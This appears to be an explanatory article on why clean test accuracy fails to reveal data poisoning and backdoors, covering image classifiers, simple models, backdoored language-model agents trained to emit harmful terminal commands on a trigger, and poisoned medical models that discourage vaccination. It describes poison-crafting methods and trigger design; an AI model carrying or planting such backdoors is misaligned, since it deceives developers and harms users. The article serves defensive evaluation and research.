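# Why test accuracy misleads when a model has been poisoned, and what to measure instead

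## What does test accuracy measure, and what can poisoning change?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds to or alters the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generates signatures for recognising computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

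Developers usually check a model by its test accuracy, the share of examples it gets right among those it wasn't trained on. They notice when poisoning lowers test accuracy, but some poisoning leaves it unchanged, and they then deploy a model with a good score and a hidden fault.

### The score and what it rests on

Suppose a carmaker wants a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to recognise road signs. The carmaker collects photographs, labels each one correctly ("stop", "speed limit" and so on) and splits them into a training set and a test set. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs match the labels as well as possible. The carmaker then runs the model on the test set, which was not used in training, and counts the correct answers. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*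 (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), users normally deploy a model if the test result is satisfactory, assuming that it will do as well on other data.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) writes that "anything goes on the training set." Hardt means that model builders may use any methods they like and then choose between them using the test set. The phrase also describes an attacker's position fairly well.

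To see what the test set can decide, it helps to write the score down. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express it as an average error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The model is f, the n test photos are xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, and ℓ is the penalty for each answer. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a right one 0, R̂ is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is 1 − R̂. The carmaker cares about the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over all the photos the same source could supply, not just the n in the test.

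Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading R̂ as a measure of R. The test photos must be independent of the model, so they must not be used in training. They must be separate random draws from one fixed distribution (which photos turn up, and how often). There must also be enough of them. With 1,000 photos and an accuracy of 95%, chance alone can easily put the figure off by about a percentage point.

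None of these conditions requires the training set to be free of poisoned data. The carmaker can meet all of them with a model trained on poisoned photos, and the score will still be a sound estimate of the average error on clean photos from the same source.

Extending a test result from that source to the road requires one more assumption, which *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) writes as an equation. Training examples come from a distribution p\*, the inputs the model receives in use come from a distribution q\*, and people usually assume that q\* = p\*. Under this assumption, the same kinds of photo turn up equally often in training and in use, and the relation between photo and label stays the same.

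Security researchers call this assumption stationarity. Snow on the signs can break it by accident. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that an attacker can also break it deliberately, with some control over either the training data or the later inputs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already observed that essentially all data-mining algorithms assumed the data arise independently of what the data miner does, whereas spammers and fraudsters change their behaviour to get past the classifier.

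Even without an attacker, a model's test score doesn't fully determine how it will behave in real use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave quite differently once deployed. Training that selects only for the score picks arbitrarily among such models, and poisoning lets an attacker influence which one it picks.

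Researchers who study poisoning call ordinary test accuracy *clean accuracy*, because nobody has tampered with the test inputs. It applies to models that choose among fixed labels. For models that write text, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the broader term "clean performance", which covers whatever measures suit the task.

### Tampering, and who is in a position to do it

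In *model poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the model's weights directly, or with the updates that participants send during federated learning, where many parties jointly train a model through a central server. A model can therefore be poisoned even if every example in its training set is genuine.

Attackers can poison a model in several ways. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe outsiders who put corrupted material on the web for data-gathering bots to collect, and others who send bad samples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter. Developers are also exposed when they download a model that strangers trained and adapt it to a new task. Some pay an outside firm to do the training because it takes a lot of computing power, and so give up control over the whole process.

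The harm any of these people can do depends on how much they control. If an attacker controls all the training data, Barreno and colleagues find it hard to see how a model could learn anything useful. A claim that a model is secure therefore means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. A threat model for the road-sign classifier might assume that the attacker wants it to label certain stop signs as speed-limit signs. It might also assume that the attacker can supply up to 1% of the training photos and choose their labels, but cannot see the other photos or access the training code.

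The 1% in this statement is the *poison rate*, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If the training set has 50,000 photos, the attacker controls 500 of them.

Changing one assumption in this scenario changes the problem. If the carmaker's staff label every photo by hand, the attacker can't choose the labels and has to slip in photos whose labels look right, which is called clean-label poisoning. If an outside firm does the training, the attacker may be the firm itself, which controls the data, the code and the weights.

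Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge also matter. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing and can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs, with cases in between. Testers assume a white-box attacker, even though that is often unrealistic, because they want to know the worst case. Barreno and colleagues likewise follow the custom in computer security of overestimating the opponent when in doubt.

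### Availability attacks and integrity attacks

The most important distinction for reading an accuracy figure is between integrity and availability, two concepts from computer security. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) applied them to systems that learn. Its running example was an intrusion detection system, which labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. An integrity attack gets intrusions through as normal traffic, producing false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that the system becomes unusable and its administrators may have to switch it off.

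In 2010, Barreno and colleagues gave examples of integrity and availability attacks on spam filters. In an integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words appear can't distinguish the two messages, so once it has retrained on the harmless one it may let the advertisement pass. In an availability attack, the attacker sends obvious spam padded with everyday words until the filter associates those words with spam and begins to block normal mail.

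The two terms have since changed meaning. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper considered systems with only two classes, harmful and harmless, and mainly distinguished attacks that let harmful things in from attacks that keep harmless things out. That distinction doesn't fit a road-sign classifier, which has many classes, none of them "harmful". Current usage, as in NIST's taxonomy, classifies attacks by how widely the errors spread. An *availability attack* by poisoning makes the model worse in general, so ordinary accuracy falls. An *integrity attack* changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker chooses.

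The same attack can fall into different categories under the older and newer definitions. Cinà and colleagues imagine a company that floods people with spam containing a rival's name until their filters discard the rival's genuine promotions. Under the 2006 definitions, this would be a narrowly aimed availability attack because legitimate mail fails to arrive. Under the current ones, it is closer to an integrity attack because everyone else's mail arrives as before and the filter's overall accuracy hardly changes.

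Ordinary testing copes fairly well with availability attacks. NIST notes that monitoring the standard performance metrics usually reveals them, although a developer would prefer to find out before the model is finished. Cinà and colleagues add that an outside trainer who tried most attacks of this type would fail the customer's acceptance test. (There are exceptions. Some poisoning makes a model slower or hungrier for energy and keeps its accuracy intact.)

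Standard metrics are a poor guide to integrity attacks. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested that defenders build a special test set from known intrusions and variants of them. A model that misses a disproportionate number of these may have been trained on tampered data. The suggestion is sensible, but the defender needs some idea of what the attacker is trying to get past the model.

### A stop sign with a sticker on it

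The best-known integrity attack on an image classifier comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which a customer outsources the training of a network. The customer keeps back a set of labelled photos, tests the returned network on them, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target a\*. A malicious trainer can return a network that meets the target and classifies street signs correctly in most circumstances, but classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it has a particular sticker on it. A self-driving car that relied on this network might drive through the junction without stopping.

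The hidden behaviour is a *backdoor*, and the sticker is its *trigger*. Gu and colleagues define two aims for the attacker. The backdoored network must have an accuracy of at least a\* on the customer's held-out photos, and it must give a different answer from an honestly trained network on every input that contains the trigger. In a targeted attack, the trainer also chooses that answer, in this case "speed limit".

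An attacker can do this without running the training. It can be enough to add the sticker to some photos of stop signs, change their labels to "speed limit" and get them into the training set. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights so that the model associates the sticker with that label. To trigger the error on the road, someone must later put a real sticker on a real stop sign.

Some integrity attacks have no trigger. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses one input in advance, such as a car camera's view of the stop sign at a particular crossing, and prepares training examples that cause the model to get it wrong. Nobody has to alter the sign afterwards. A backdoor has a broader effect, because it works on any stop sign to which the attacker can attach a sticker.

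To measure a backdoor, a tester needs photos with the trigger in them. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Pick your Poison* (2023) uses clean accuracy to measure a model's utility and ASR to measure its integrity, where a low ASR is good.

*BITE* (2022), which deals with backdoors in text classifiers, computes ASR only on test items whose true label is not already the attacker's target. Otherwise, correct predictions would count as successful attacks. Suppose the attacker wants every sign with a sticker to be labelled "speed limit", and a tester photographs 500 stickered signs, of which 100 really are speed-limit signs. A clean model that labels every sign correctly would have an ASR of 20% if all 500 were counted. Excluding the 100 speed-limit signs lowers its ASR to zero. If a poisoned model labels 380 of the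 remaining 400 signs "speed limit", its ASR is 95%.

### The same sticker on an honest model

Stickers can also fool a classifier that nobody has poisoned. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. NIST mentions one in which black and white stickers on road signs mislead a sign classifier. News reports and even technical summaries tend to confuse evasion with poisoning, since both result in a car misreading a stop sign.

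Evasion attacks and backdoors differ in where the weakness comes from. An evasion attack exploits a weakness left by honest training, and the attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to work. Gu and colleagues compare this to exploiting a bug in a well-meant program. With a backdoor, they note, the attacker creates the weakness and so is free to choose the trigger, which can be much less conspicuous, such as a plain Post-it note. They also expected backdoors to remain possible even if evasion attacks were solved, because neural networks are designed to recognize properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently.

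The attacks also differ in timing. Evasion happens entirely after training, targeted poisoning happens entirely before the model goes into use, and a backdoor requires the attacker to act at both stages. The defender therefore has to check where the photos, labels and weights came from as well as inspect the inputs.

We can't tell from a single misread sign which attack took place, or whether there was one, because the sticker may have covered too many of the letters. To distinguish a backdoor from a photograph that is hard to read, we need to show the same stickered sign to a model trained on unpoisoned data and compare the results.

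### What "trustworthy accuracy" would mean

People who deploy models want an accuracy figure they can rely on even if somebody had a motive to tamper. "Trustworthy accuracy" describes this goal, but it has no agreed formula and no tool measures it as a percentage. A working definition is *accuracy backed by evidence that an attacker within a stated threat model has not changed the model's behaviour*. This is narrower than trustworthy AI, which also covers fairness and explainability.

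The evidence may be a measurement, such as a low attack success rate (ASR) on the triggers a tester has tried, or a proof, such as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model provably gets right whatever an attacker of stated strength does. Either way, the result holds only for the threat model it assumes. For example, evidence that covers an attacker who controls 1% of the training photos does not apply to one who can edit the weights.

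A more general argument by Freiesleben and Zezulka supports building the definition this way. They take from the theory of psychological testing the view that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the score itself. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M of some models F, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. An evaluator should state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They do not discuss poisoning, but the scheme is easy to apply to it. A proper test set is enough to show that a classifier gets 95% of clean photos right, but the claim that it will read 95% of the signs on the road correctly also needs the assumption that nobody has trained it to do otherwise. If a carmaker has tested the classifier only with yellow stickers,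 its evidence for that assumption covers only yellow stickers.

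## How can a poisoned model keep its score on a clean test set?

Accuracy is an average over the test inputs, so each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it appears. If an attacker changes a model's answers only on inputs that rarely appear, accuracy stays almost the same, because it can change by at most the fraction of test inputs whose answers changed.

### The disagreement bound

Suppose a carmaker could train two road-sign classifiers, g on clean photos only and f on the same photos plus some poisoned ones. Show both of them a clean photo X with true label Y. If they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, and the photo adds nothing to the gap between their accuracies. The gap comes entirely from photos on which they disagree:

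acc(g) − acc(f) = P(g right, f wrong) − P(f right, g wrong)

The two events on the right can't happen together, and in both of them the classifiers disagree. The gap therefore can't exceed the probability of disagreement:

|acc(g) − acc(f)| ≤ P(f(X) ≠ g(X))

If a poisoned model f differs from a clean model g only on stop signs with a yellow sticker, and one photo in a million shows such a sign, their accuracies differ by at most 0.0001 percentage points. That holds even if f misreads every stickered sign.

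The bound doesn't hold in reverse, because two classifiers with 95% accuracy can disagree on as many as 10% of photos if they make their mistakes on different ones. Gains on some classes can also offset losses on others. In one of the traffic-sign networks that Gu and colleagues backdoored, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. Overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.3%.

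### What 10,000 test photos can detect

With 10,000 photos and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error of the test score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. An unpoisoned model whose true accuracy is 95% could easily score from 94.6% to 95.4%.

Now suppose the poisoned model misclassifies every sign in a group that makes up 0.2% of inputs. The test set contains about 20 of these signs. A clean model would get 19 right and the poisoned model none, so the score drops by 0.19 points, which is less than one standard error. Collecting four times as many photos would only halve the standard error.

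A rare trigger is even harder to catch. If it occurs once in a million inputs, the chance that it appears in the test set is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. When it does appear, it adds one error in 10,000. The carmaker would need about three million photos for a 95% chance of including at least one example. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally. Gu and colleagues put theirs in the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits, after checking that this corner was always dark in the clean images.

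### Why training learns both behaviours

The bound allows a poisoned model to keep its score, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training would produce such a model.

The easiest case to follow is a linear classifier, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If a pixel is black in every clean image, its brightness is zero and its weight has no effect on any clean answer. A poisoned image with that pixel lit can give the weight a large value, and anyone who later lights the pixel can push the total over the threshold. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poisoned example is enough. When it lies entirely in a direction that clean data don't use, the poisoned classifier gives the same answer as the clean one on every clean input. The probability of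 disagreement is zero, and no clean test set of any size can reveal the backdoor. (They did not study whether a filter for unusual training examples would remove the poison first.)

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) generalises this idea, which it describes as "learning two classifiers in one". It defines *memorization capacity* as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a type of model can attach arbitrary labels while still agreeing with the true classifier on real data. In one example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label changes once, at 0.5, and the learner may use models that change their answer up to five times. That leaves four spare changes, and each pair can flip the answer at an isolated point, so a model can contain two backdoors. Manoj and Blum prove that some spare capacity, on inputs the attacker can produce,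 is both necessary and sufficient for a backdoor that does not change the model's answers on clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the amount of clean data, so their share of the training set can be tiny.

Large neural networks have plenty of spare capacity. Gu and colleagues imagined adding a second network to a classifier to detect the trigger and override the classifier's output, and found that a single ordinary network could do both jobs. Their digit classifier had first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger, and their traffic-sign networks had groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

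Training uses this capacity because the trigger is easy to learn. Stop signs vary in angle, distance and lighting, but the sticker looks much the same each time and always comes with the same label. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which compares nine attacks, the training error fell much faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data, and it fell faster for stronger attacks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) connects this with simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple predictive features before complex ones.

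Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate exactly how poisoning affects the accuracy of a very small model, a single artificial neuron with a quadratic term that separates two overlapping clouds of points. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one cloud by a fixed trigger and relabels it. For small π, the change in clean accuracy is of order π², so using a tenth as much poison makes the change roughly a hundred times smaller. To first order, the poison moves the boundary so that one class gains as much accuracy as the other loses. The quadratic term, which is zero in a clean model, grows in proportion to π and comes to detect the trigger.

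This detector makes the attack easier. If the attacker has a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong to succeed as often against a purely linear model, but only about three times as strong against the model with the detector. In a test based on the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s, with π at 1%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97% with the detector and 15% without it. The mathematics covers one neuron, but Seddik and Seddik also found that neural networks were easier to attack when training adapted their features than when it left them fixed.

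### Backdoors, single targets and subpopulations

Attackers have found three main ways to confine the damage, which differ in how many clean inputs the model has to answer differently. For a backdoor, the number can be zero. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger and trained 90 networks, one for every pair of true digit and false label. The unpoisoned network classified 99.5% of clean images correctly. The poisoned networks' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and some were slightly lower. When the pixel was lit, the poisoned networks gave at least 99.91% of images the attacker's label.

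A backdoor is no use where the attacker can't get the trigger into the input, for example at a staffed security desk where nobody can walk up to the camera in odd glasses. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, therefore used targeted poisoning, with clean labels. To have a particular fish classified as a dog, they started from a photo b of a dog and computed a poison image p:

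p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the photo of the fish, and φ(x) is the list of features that the network extracts from an image x before its last layer. The first term brings the poison close to the fish in those features, and the second, weighted by β, keeps the poison looking like the dog, so a person correctly labels it "dog". When the developer retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes turns so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish falls there too because its features are close to the poison's.

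Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times, with a different target each time and one poison image among 1,801 training images, and it always worked. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. The average drop is about two of the 1,099 test images, one of which was probably the target. Yet the decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. Spare capacity helps explain why the attack always worked. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit all of them.

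The attack was harder when the developer retrained the whole network, because the early layers learned to distinguish the poison images from the target. In one set of trials with full retraining, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poison images, each with a faint overlay of the target, to succeed about 60% of the time. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended such attacks to networks that the attacker cannot inspect, and *MetaPoison* (2020) made them work on networks trained from scratch.

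*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a group of similar inputs, such as people of a certain age and ethnicity in a face dataset, rather than on one input or all of them. The attacker adds mislabeled examples from that group to the training data. The attack needs no trigger, and it also works on members of the group that the attacker has never seen. In a model that predicts income from census data, it reduced accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%.

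They measure the rise in the error rate inside the group, which they call target damage, and the rise outside it, which they call collateral damage. If the group makes up a share q of all inputs, the overall loss of accuracy is

q × target damage + (1 − q) × collateral damage

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, researchers divided the images into 100 clusters and attacked them one at a time. For the five worst-hit clusters in a large network, accuracy fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points on the attacked cluster and 1.3 points on other images. If the cluster holds 1% of the inputs, overall accuracy falls by about 1.9 points, with two thirds of the loss coming from images outside the cluster. That is larger than the sampling error on 10,000 images, so a developer who knew that a clean model would score 86% could notice that something was wrong,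 but one who didn't know would probably accept 84% as an ordinary result.

Higher clean accuracy did not make the models safer. A small network with 80% clean accuracy suffered about half as much target damage as the large one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries specific to each subpopulation, which would make it easier to damage performance on one without affecting the rest.

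### Backdoors and flipped labels in simple classifiers

The same can happen in models simpler than deep networks. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both draw straight boundaries between classes, and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (the standard collection of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format).

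The backdoor attack put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and changed their labels to class 0. For comparison, an availability attack called label flipping gave the same share of images a random wrong label and left the pictures unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on clean test images at each poison rate, with a minus sign marking a gain.

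| Data and model | Clean model's accuracy | Loss from label flipping (5 / 10 / 20%) | Loss from backdoor (5 / 10 / 20%) | Backdoor ASR (5 / 10 / 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 / 4.15 / 7.05 | −0.05 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 98.6 / 98.9 / 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 / 3.55 / 4.95 | 0.70 / −0.15 / 1.15 | 99.6 / 99.6 / 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 100 / 100 / 100% |
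| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 / 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 96.7 / 98.8 / 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 / 6.60 / 6.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 3.30 | 99.3 / 99.5 / 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 99.2 / 100 / 100% |

The backdoor worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images in all 18 conditions. It never changed clean accuracy by more than 1.15 points on MNIST or 3.30 points on Fashion-MNIST. With 2,000 test images the standard error is between 0.5 and 1 point, so only the 3.30-point loss is clearly larger than sampling error. Label flipping at the same rates lowered the accuracy of the two linear models by 1.9 to 7.05 points, which a developer who knew the unpoisoned model's score would have a good chance of noticing.

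The random forest lost almost no accuracy even when a fifth of its labels were wrong. Its accuracy therefore doesn't reveal label flipping, though the flipping did little harm in this case because the vote among the trees seems to have cancelled most of the random errors. Voting doesn't cancel a backdoor, because the poisoned images all link the trigger to the same label. The random forest had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, yet the trigger worked on it almost every time.

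Khan and Abusaqer's small study used one fixed random seed, one conspicuous trigger and rather high poison rates, since even 5% means 400 tampered images. It still shows that a simple model poisoned by an unsophisticated attacker can keep its score on a clean test set.

### When the score does drop

A poisoned model can fail to keep its clean score if it has too little spare capacity, meaning room to change its answers on the attacker's inputs without changing them on clean ones. Manoj and Blum give an example with no spare capacity, in which the boundary is a straight line or plane through the origin and the clean data fill a convex region without gaps. Any change to the boundary then changes the answer on some clean inputs. The poisoned model therefore can't match the original on every clean input, though an attacker may accept some mismatches. Spare capacity depends on the data as much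 as on the model, since even a linear classifier has some if the clean images leave a pixel unused.

A higher poison rate can also lower accuracy on clean data. In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, the error on clean images rose as the share of backdoored images grew. In Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor tests, the largest drop in clean accuracy occurred in a linear model at the highest rate, 20%. They had altered existing images instead of adding new ones, so the model had 1,600 fewer clean examples to learn from, which may explain some of the drop.

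Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) found in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that a poisoned model's clean accuracy rose with the strength of the trigger in its training images. They poisoned 5% of the training data for a two-class image classifier and varied the trigger's strength. They attribute the result to the model easily separating strongly marked images from the rest and so using less of its capacity on them, whereas faintly marked images look like ordinary ones with wrong labels. An attacker who makes the trigger faint to get it past human reviewers therefore loses some clean accuracy. But if the trigger has to be modest in use, making it very strong in training doesn't help either, because the attack's success rate peaks at a middling training strength and then declines.

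Attackers may also accept lower accuracy on clean data to help a backdoor survive retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier for American road signs on Swedish ones, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6%. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 100 before retraining, accuracy fell to 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones.

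A drop in the score exposes an attack only if the tester knows what the score should have been. Another of Gu and colleagues' poisoned networks had a picture of a bomb as its trigger. Its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 12 points lower than the unpoisoned network's, but its overall accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned network. A customer who had asked for 85% and checked only overall accuracy would have accepted it.

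## Does ordinary benchmarking miss poison in language models and agents?

Developers mostly test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Like test accuracy, a benchmark score is an average that a backdoor can leave unchanged. It is less obvious that a backdoor would survive all the training a modern language model goes through.

Language models are trained in several stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. *Post-training* then turns it into a useful assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, then use preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Some add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

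Many language models now work as *agents*, meaning a program carries out the commands they write. Besides producing harmful text, as a poisoned chatbot can, a poisoned agent can delete files or run an attacker's software on the user's computer.

### A backdoor planted in pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed poisoned agents through the whole training process. They pretrained models of the published Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each poisoned model learned from 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from documents linking a trigger to a harmful command. All the post-training data were clean. They trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds, and put one unpoisoned model of each size through the same stages as a control.

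Hu and colleagues assume a limited attacker, who can get documents into the pretraining data but knows nothing about the developer's methods and can't alter any later stage. They tried two kinds of trigger. An ordinary trigger is text that can turn up naturally in a user's request, so the attacker has nothing more to do once the agent is in use. A rare trigger is a string that people don't write by accident, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page.

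After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter (4B) models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks of common sense and school science, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Hu and colleagues then compared the finished agents on 300 requests for terminal commands. The poisoned agents began the command correctly 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent, and got it entirely right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. They never wrote the harmful command on these requests. When requests contained the ordinary trigger, the poisoned agents wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of them. The unpoisoned agents never wrote it, with or without a trigger, so the poison must have caused this behavior.

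Hu and colleagues conclude that testing capability on clean inputs "gives no hint that the backdoor is present." But their tests could easily have missed a loss of two or three percentage points, because with 300 requests and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about 2.8 points. One of the five benchmarks was near chance level for models this small, so poisoning could hardly have lowered their accuracy on it. The 58.5% is also an average over all the poisoned 4B models, including some in which the backdoor barely worked. A more precise test might have found a small loss of accuracy, but a backdoor doesn't have to cause one.

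The clean training did little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's success rate within 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Straight after pretraining, it had averaged only 30.2%, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests, and that the backdoor began to work once clean fine-tuning taught it the format. A developer who tested the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

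### Success in one attempt and in 32

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmful command on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. Hu and colleagues sent each request 32 times. They report the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The table gives both shares for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

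| Trigger | Model size | One attempt | Within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) |
| Ordinary | 4B | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Rare | 0.6B | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| Rare | 1.7B | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| Rare | 4B | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

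If every request had the same chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − (1 − p)³². For the rare trigger at 4B, p is 1.8%, which gives about 44%. The measured figure was 10.5%, so a small share of the requests must account for most of the successes, and the rest hardly ever set off the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt figure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But an attacker usually reaches many users with different requests, rather than one user who repeats the same request 32 times, so the one-attempt rate is the better starting point. If 32 unrelated requests contain the rare trigger, the formula gives a 44% chance that at least one attack succeeds. The 32-attempt figure of 10.5% therefore understates the risk from the rare trigger. For a single request with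 the ordinary trigger, the risk is 50.9%, and the 32-attempt figure of 92.7% overstates it.

False alarms, where a poisoned agent writes the harmful command without the rare trigger, should also be measured over repeated attempts. When the trigger was removed from the test requests, the poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, but up to 1.0% of requests produced it at least once in 32 attempts.

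### Medical models whose scores did fall

In Hu and colleagues' experiment there was little or nothing for the benchmarks to detect, but a medical example is less clear. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on poisoned answers to questions about patients' notes. They made one model that discouraged vaccination, one that recommended dangerous drug combinations and one that ordered unnecessary tests, and fine-tuned a matched clean model for each.

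The clean vaccine model recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients, and the poisoned one for 20.4%. Poisoning raised recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 0.5% to 60.2%, and of MRI scans from 45.5% to 97.0%. The poisoning used no trigger, so the models gave this advice whenever the subject came up.

Yang and colleagues then gave all six models three standard sets of medical questions. They describe the clean and poisoned models' scores as similar, which can be checked using the standard errors they publish. On MedMCQA, which uses medical entrance exam questions, the clean vaccine model scored 73.58% and the poisoned one 69.88%, with standard errors of 0.68 and 0.72 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.68² + 0.72²), or 0.99 points, so the drop of 3.70 points is 3.7 standard errors. The last column below shows the drop in standard errors for every pair of models.

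| Model | Benchmark | Clean | Poisoned | Change in points | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | MedQA | 81.93% | 78.87% | −3.06 | −1.9 |
| Vaccines | MedMCQA | 73.58% | 69.88% | −3.70 | −3.7 |
| Vaccines | PubMedQA | 64.30% | 62.30% | −2.00 | −0.9 |
| Drugs | MedQA | 80.83% | 80.20% | −0.63 | −0.4 |
| Drugs | MedMCQA | 73.06% | 71.72% | −1.34 | −1.4 |
| Drugs | PubMedQA | 67.70% | 61.20% | −6.50 | −3.1 |
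| Tests | MedQA | 80.20% | 81.46% | +1.26 | +0.8 |
| Tests | MedMCQA | 72.36% | 72.70% | +0.34 | +0.4 |
| Tests | PubMedQA | 61.60% | 64.30% | +2.70 | +1.3 |

Two of the nine differences, the vaccine model's on MedMCQA and the drug model's on PubMedQA, are too large to put down to the choice of questions, even allowing for the number of comparisons. "Similar" is therefore too generous a description of those two results. The calculation treats the two scores in each comparison as independent, which probably overstates the error because both models answered the same questions.

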